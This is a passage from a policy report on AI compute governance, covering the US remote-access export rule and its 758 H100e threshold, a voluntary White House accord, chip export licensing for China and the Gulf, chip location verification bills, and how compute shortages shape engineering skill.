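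The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. Sites that share their work count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This makes it harder for a customer to stay below the threshold by splitting work across sites. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

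The rule reverses part of a policy the Bureau stated in 2009 and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the Bureau has the authority for all of the change, because the Bureau had earlier supported a bill to grant such power and Congress has not passed it. A court could therefore narrow the rule.

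Compliance may also be difficult because operators may need to identify their customers' customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle them to ask. But the rule gives them a strong incentive to find out. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must obtain records of a data center's customer checks. If the data center refuses to provide them, the exporter must treat the refusal as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping anything.

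The threshold of 758 H100e is less than 1/130 the size of a frontier cluster, and it covers many small operators. The US government can hope to reach them because they all want chips from a few American designers, whereas the original argument relied on there being few operators. Other governments can add their own requirements. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

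### Who signed the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

All five of the largest AI developers are covered, counting Google DeepMind as part of Google. Only some of the largest chip owners are covered. Google, Meta and xAI, which signed, owned about 39% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave, which did not sign, owned another 39%. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity from those four companies.

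Like the state laws and the EU's act, the accord therefore applies to the companies that decide what to train. It would not require Microsoft or Oracle to notice or act if a signatory broke its promises.

### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold covers more of the smaller clusters that could train a dangerous model, but it also covers far more operators. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty that would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100e, the equivalent of two ordinary AI servers.

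The table compares this threshold with others. The last column shows the largest number of clusters of each size that could have existed at the end of 2025, calculated by dividing the world's 20 million H100e by each threshold.

| Threshold | H100e | IT power with Abilene's chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Most clusters possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 | 13 kW | 25 years | 1,250,000 |
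| US remote access rule | 758 | 0.6 MW | 6 months | 26,000 |
| Frontier cluster | 100,000 | 81 MW | 1.5 days | 200 |

The real numbers are much lower, because many chips are in clusters far above the threshold. Epoch AI's June count included only 24 sites above 100,000 H100e. But the table shows that the argument from small numbers quickly fails as the threshold falls. At MIRI's threshold, regulators would have to deal with universities, hospitals and small companies, and satellite images would be useless because a 13 kW cluster fits in a cupboard.

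MIRI's threshold makes sense for its goal, because a treaty meant to last for decades has to start very low if better algorithms keep reducing the computing a dangerous model needs. Sastry and colleagues instead recommend excluding small-scale computing to protect privacy, and reviewing the thresholds periodically. The disagreement is mainly about how dangerous a model trained on a small cluster could become, and how soon.

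### Could the rules serve the companies they regulate?

Large operators know more about their clusters than any regulator does. They rarely publish full failure records or say how they divide their chips, so officials would depend on them for the facts needed to set a threshold or security standard. The companies could use this advantage to argue for rules they already meet. Industry experts also helped develop the case for such rules. Sastry, for example, worked at OpenAI, although he and his colleagues warn in their paper that controls on computing could concentrate power.

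A regulator can rely less on operators' own accounts by collecting evidence from independent sources. Chip makers know what they sold, grid companies know how much power a site draws, and satellite images show what a company has built. These sources are less useful for learning what happens inside a cluster, so a regulator would also need to hire people who have run one.

Rules could also protect large operators from competition, because compliance costs don't grow in proportion to a cluster's size. An H100 with its share of a server costs about $40,000, so a cluster of 100,000 costs about $4 billion and a cluster of 758 costs about $30 million. If checks and audits cost each operator $5 million a year, that would equal about 0.1% of the larger cluster's cost and 16% of the smaller one's.

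Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition, because their proposals apply only to operators of very large clusters and to customers whose work costs at least tens of millions of dollars. The arithmetic supports them at that size, but the argument doesn't apply to a low threshold like that of the US remote access rule, or to a licensing system that limits the number of operators.

Even with a high threshold, a government that oversees AI through eight or nine companies may over time become reluctant to let that number grow, while its competition authorities are trying to bring in new ones. If duties applied automatically to any company that passed the threshold, oversight would not depend on keeping the group small.

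### What few operators mean for a joint slowdown

According to Sastry and colleagues, governments could change the overall pace of AI progress through computing power. An agreement to slow down is easier to reach and keep when there are few operators. If each party independently had a 95% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them would do so is about 66% with eight parties and less than 1% with a hundred. However, competitors that agree to limit what they produce may break competition law, so the companies would probably need their governments' approval.

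A limit on new clusters would be the easiest rule to agree on. Satellites can show land clearing and construction, and a large American site usually takes a year or more to build, which gives other parties time to object. A company that puts chips into an existing building, as xAI did in Memphis, would give much less warning.

A limit on training at existing clusters would be harder to check. Operators would want to move their chips from training to serving customers rather than leave them idle, and other parties would have to trust that they had done so. If Abilene sat idle, it would forgo about $1.6 billion a month, based on the Carnegie model's estimate of nearly $200 million a month for 100 MW.

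The line between training and serving is also becoming less clear. Ord describes how a developer can have a model work on problems for a long time, keep its best answers, and train a new model on them. Repeating this could improve the models quickly. To an operator, much of that work would look like serving, since each problem needs only a few chips. The operator might recognize it because the answers would stay inside the site instead of going out to users. An agreement would have to say whether such work counts as training, and operators would have to monitor outgoing traffic as well as chips and hours.

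A slowdown among American companies alone would need no foreign inspectors, but it would let Chinese developers catch up. Chinese developers are far behind in computing capacity, so American companies could slow down for a while without losing their lead in chips. A longer slowdown would need China's agreement and some way to verify compliance. Operators outside China could report on the chips they rent to Chinese companies. Outside analysts have located only a minority of the chips inside China, so the other parties would need access to Chinese sites or to the chip makers' sales records.

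## Limits on who else can build a frontier cluster

A government can also try to keep new operators out by withholding what they need. The United States is best placed to do this because American companies design most of the world's AI chips. Its export controls also cover many chips made in Taiwan, since the factories there use American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants the licences.

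The table shows how far US rules withheld each input in December 2026.

| Input | What the rules withhold | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Advanced chips and servers, for buyers without a licence in about 45 countries | Huawei's chips, which are slower and scarce |
| Network equipment | Little by itself, except from blacklisted companies such as Huawei | Ethernet parts from many suppliers |
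| Rented computing | More than 758 H100e for Chinese companies without a licence | Chinese cloud companies |
| Technical help | Unpublished technology for the controlled chips | Papers, free software and new staff |
| Vendor support | Repairs to chips that the vendor knows someone exported illegally | The buyer's own technicians |

The number of countries comes from Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), which counts about 40 before November 2026 and five more since then.

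### From chip limits to approved operators

The first controls, in October 2022, partly targeted clusters. A chip needed a licence for China only if it was fast and could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers the H800, which did AI arithmetic as fast as an H100 but exchanged data at 400 GB/s instead of 900. The slower exchange made it harder to split a large model across chips, but anyone in China could still buy as many H800s as Nvidia would sell.

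A year later, the Bureau dropped the connection limit and tightened the limits on speed, which ended sales of the H800. The Bureau said the changes closed loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The 2023 rules also covered chips bought abroad "for" a Chinese company, but they didn't expressly mention renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips.

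In autumn 2024, the Bureau extended Validated End-User, an older programme for trusted foreign buyers, to data centers outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Exporters normally apply for licences to make particular shipments, but under this programme a data center could apply once for itself. It had to disclose its owners and customers, describe its security and accept inspections. If US officials approved it, suppliers could ship chips there without separate licences.

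The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have applied the same idea to most of the world. Its aim was to give large clusters to companies and countries that accepted security conditions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The United States and 18 allies faced few limits, and countries under a US arms embargo could expect refusals. Buyers in all other countries had four main routes:

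| Route | Who could use it | Approximate limit |
|---|---|---|
| Small order | One buyer | 1,700 H100e a year |
| Country quota | All buyers in a country without special approval | 50,000 H100e in total through 2027 |
| National approval | A company approved for one country | 320,000 H100e by the end of 2027 |
| Universal approval | A company from the US or one of the 18 allies | 7% of its own AI computing capacity in any one country, and 25% in all of them |

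The country quota was half of what a frontier cluster needs, so in practice a company would have needed one of the two approvals to build one. Even universal approval favoured the largest companies. A company needed at least 1.43 million H100e worldwide to put 100,000 in one country under the 7% limit. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, only Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta owned that many. Oracle, with 1 million, could have put 70,000 in Abu Dhabi, far fewer than the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would hold.

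The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. Companies never had to comply with the quotas, so there is no evidence of how well they would have worked. The remote access rule of November 2026 formally removed the diffusion rule and ended the 2024 data center scheme, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

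### What applies in December 2026

The United States now has no worldwide chip quotas, but a cluster's location and users both affect whether its chips need a licence.

| Destination or user | Licence requirement |
|---|---|
| Buyers in China | Case-by-case decisions for chips like the H200, and probable refusal for faster ones |
| Chinese companies buying chips abroad | Probable refusal |
| Chinese companies renting more than 758 H100e abroad | Case-by-case decisions |
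| UAE | Licence, unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list |
| Saudi Arabia | Licence |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent and the supplier reports monthly |
| France, the UK and Japan | None based on location |

The remote access rule applies in every foreign country, so a data center operator in France also needs a licence to rent more than 758 H100e to a Chinese company. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not exempt American companies' foreign data centers. The threshold is less than half the diffusion rule's small-order limit.

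The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia therefore has a reason to check its data centers even if American officials can't visit them.

The rule's introduction could also affect older clusters. The Bureau now says the 2023 controls always covered chips for a data center where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the Bureau wants companies that broke this requirement to come forward. If a court accepted the Bureau's reading, a cloud company that had built a cluster mostly for one Chinese customer could have broken the law years before the new rule. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about past projects "contestable".

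### Why so few H200s reached China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would deny licenses to export the H200 and similar chips to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case decisions for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. An H200 has a total processing performance of 15,832, the same as an H100, so it counts as one H100e. Abilene's chips score about 40,000, well above the limit.

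To protect American buyers, an exporter has to show that its sales to China won't delay US orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. It can ship China at most half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory also has to test samples in the United States to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims. The government introduced a 25% tariff on the same class of chips at about the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It can collect the tariff on chips made in Taiwan because they have to pass through the United States for testing.

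Other conditions cover how the Chinese buyer runs its cluster. It has to screen its customers and limit what they can rent. The licence application has to list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. American officials would struggle to check compliance inside China, and their main sanction would be to refuse the next shipment.

By May, the Bureau had given Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the car maker BYD permission to buy 272,000 chips, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026), a German news summary, puts the total approved for all buyers at 879,868, about a quarter of the number requested. That total has at least as much computing capacity as all the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

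Far fewer H200s reached mainland China, mainly because China's government restricted imports to encourage companies to use domestic chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000.

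Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips from the H100 and H200 family to China in the quarter that ended in October. If an H200 costs $30,000, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, so most of them can't be part of those sales. On 17 November, Nvidia said without giving a reason that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The licensing policy still exists, but as of December 2026 a Chinese company can't depend on it to build a cluster.

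The January rule also left the presumption of denial in place for Chinese companies' sites abroad. According to HeadTopics, the Bureau refused requests from ByteDance and Alibaba for more than 1.1 million chips for data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. A Chinese company was therefore more likely to get permission to import H200s into China than to install them in Malaysia.

### The Gulf's terms

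The UAE has the closest thing to an approved-operator scheme still in force. In July 2026, the Bureau moved the country into a more favourable group but still required licences for AI chips, with exceptions for particular organisations (Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026)).

Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists the approved recipients as UAE government agencies, the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The list includes all five hyperscalers but not CoreWeave or Anthropic. State-owned companies don't count as government agencies, so they need their own approval.

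G42 and Core42 have only temporary approval, which ends on 6 April 2027 unless the Bureau acts, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). To stay on the list, each company has to become a "U.S. company" or win approval in a review of its compliance record and of US security interests. Becoming a U.S. company would make it easier for G42 to get chips but would give the US government more legal power over it.

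The deadline could affect who runs Stargate UAE. G42, OpenAI and Oracle are all on the list, so suppliers can currently send chips to the site without a licence if every end user is also approved. If G42's approval lapsed, it would need a licence, while Oracle could still import chips for its own use in Abu Dhabi. That is a reason for an American company to own and run the hardware.

Under a May 2025 framework, the UAE also has to match its own projects with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026). Approved Emirati operators still need a licence to rent more than 758 H100 equivalents to Chinese companies.

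Saudi Arabia has no such list, so Humain depends on licences. In November 2025, the Commerce Department let Humain and G42 each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. At the conversion rate for Abilene's chips, that is about 89,000 H100e each, just short of a frontier cluster. The US government can control how quickly Humain grows through the size of each licence, and can review the company's conduct before granting the next one.

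### Bills to check where chips are

An export licence helps only if the chips stay where the buyer said they would. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to be equipped with a way to verify their location before they are exported. Exporters would have to report signs that chips had gone elsewhere.

One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a trusted server. Light travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, and the message has to go both ways:

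maximum distance in km = 100 × time to answer in milliseconds

A chip that responds within 2 milliseconds must be within 200 km of the server that contacted it. A slow response is less conclusive, because a busy network can delay the response of a nearby chip. A check from a server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was still in or near southern Malaysia and not in China, but not whether it was in Singapore or in the Malaysian state of Johor, just across the water.

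Location checks would help against smuggling, but they can't show who is using a chip. If a data center in Johor rented its chips to a Chinese company, every chip would still be in the right place. The November rule therefore relies on customer records. Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would clarify the Bureau's authority over such rentals. Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would let Congress block exports of AI chips to China.

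### Can a government control expertise?

The United States has tried once before to control expertise in the chip industry. Besides limiting chips and machines, the October 2022 rules required Americans to get a licence before they helped Chinese factories make advanced chips. The requirement applied to US citizens, permanent residents and companies, wherever they were, and covered installing and servicing machines. American equipment makers quickly withdrew engineers from the Chinese memory maker YMTC. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto chips, told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers.

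Chinese factories kept working, and in 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. But too many of the large chips these factories produce still have defects, and Huawei can't make enough AI chips to meet demand. Losing American engineers probably contributed to this, but the factories also lost access to machines, so the two effects are hard to separate.

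A similar rule for AI clusters would probably achieve less, because the two trades differ in three ways:

| | Advanced chip factory | Frontier AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| People with the skill | Thousands per factory, in many narrow fields | Probably dozens of specialists, plus ordinary technicians |
| Published knowledge | Little, because the settings for each production step are trade secrets | A lot, including designs, free software and records of failures |
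| Need for the maker's service | High, because makers' engineers install, adjust and repair the machines | High for new equipment, but an operator's own staff can replace most parts |

Specialists are hard to control even though there are few of them. If a few dozen people are enough, a newcomer needs only a few experienced hires to train the rest, and many of the people it could hire are not American. US export law also doesn't cover published information, so Meta's papers and free software are available to Chinese operators. ByteDance's record suggests it would have little need for American advisers.

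Vendor support is easier to withhold. The Bureau already controls unpublished technology for advanced chips, and Nvidia would break the law if it knowingly repaired illegally exported ones. Losing support would hurt an operator most when it first received a new type of system, which even professional testers can struggle with, and less after it had run that system for a year. China's operators can also turn to Huawei, which sends its engineers to customers.

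Withholding rented computing from companies has mixed effects on their expertise. A company that rents a cluster learns how to train models on it, but the cloud company's staff learn how to repair the network and find faulty servers. If Chinese companies lose access to clusters in Malaysia, they will have more reason to run their own, which would teach them those maintenance skills.

### How a shortage changes the value of skill

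The computing that an operator gets from a training cluster depends on both chips and skill:

useful computing = H100e × MFU × effective training time

Suppose an operator reaches an MFU of 30% and makes progress 75% of the time, so it gets 22.5% of its chips' peak speed. If it improved those figures to 40% and 90%, it would get 36%, or 60% more work from the same chips. With 100,000 H100e, that would be equivalent to adding another 60,000.

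Buying those 60,000 would cost about $2.4 billion. An operator cut off by export controls has a much stronger reason than other operators to train engineers and write better software.

DeepSeek did this with the H800. It reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 of them, and its engineers designed the model and its software around the slow connections. They sent each token to experts on at most four servers to reduce traffic between them. They reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication, so that data could move while the others computed. DeepSeek published these methods, and other operators can use them on faster hardware.

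The gains have a limit. If controls cut an operator's chips by two-thirds, the same 60% improvement would bring it back to only 53% of its original output, and further improvements become harder after that. But the operator keeps its skills, so if it later gets more chips, whether from Huawei or because the United States relaxes its rules, it will get more work from each of them.

A chip shortage also gives engineers fewer chances to practise on very large clusters, where some failures first appear. Controls therefore probably make Chinese engineers better at using a few thousand chips efficiently but delay their experience with the largest runs. Weak domestic chips partly offset that delay, because an operator like Meituan has to coordinate more of them to do the same work.

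### Is it safer to sell to trusted operators?

Supporters of selling to approved operators argue that it lets the United States set conditions, earn money and keep foreign developers dependent on American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express. The UAE's terms are better evidence for this view, because G42 has to become a "U.S. company" or win a new approval to keep its easier access to chips after April 2027, and the UAE has promised to invest in the United States.

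How much control the United States keeps depends on who runs the chips. An American operator in Abu Dhabi can cut off a user the same day. Once a chip is in a Chinese company's own building, the US government can refuse spare parts and future sales, but it can't switch the chip off. The argument is therefore stronger for American-run clusters in the Gulf than for H200 sales to China.

Opponents answer that selling chips to a rival builds its capacity whatever the conditions of sale. If all 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong had entered mainland China, they would have increased the computing capacity that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 by more than half. Opponents also doubt that officials apply the conditions strictly. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people, reports that Kessler pressed staff to approve sales faster.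 But the Bureau turned down about three-quarters of the chips that companies had asked to sell.

The US government seems divided too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

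The argument about revenue is weak while chips are scarce. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year, but Nvidia expected no effect on its total revenue because other customers were waiting (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). If Nvidia is right, it would lose little by selling chips to those customers instead of to clusters serving China. The lost sales would matter more once supply caught up with demand.

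A third group of critics says that any restriction, even a licence with conditions, pushes buyers towards domestic chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that keeping American companies out of China could help their Chinese competitors. Some later events support him. Huawei now has more demand than it can meet, and Z.ai has reportedly trained a leading model entirely on Ascend chips.

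China restricted imports of the H200 even after the United States had approved them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries before Nvidia stopped shipping. China had also been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022, so relaxing the controls might not win back Chinese customers. The controls probably increased demand for Huawei's chips, but the limits on chip-making machines make it harder for Huawei to supply them.
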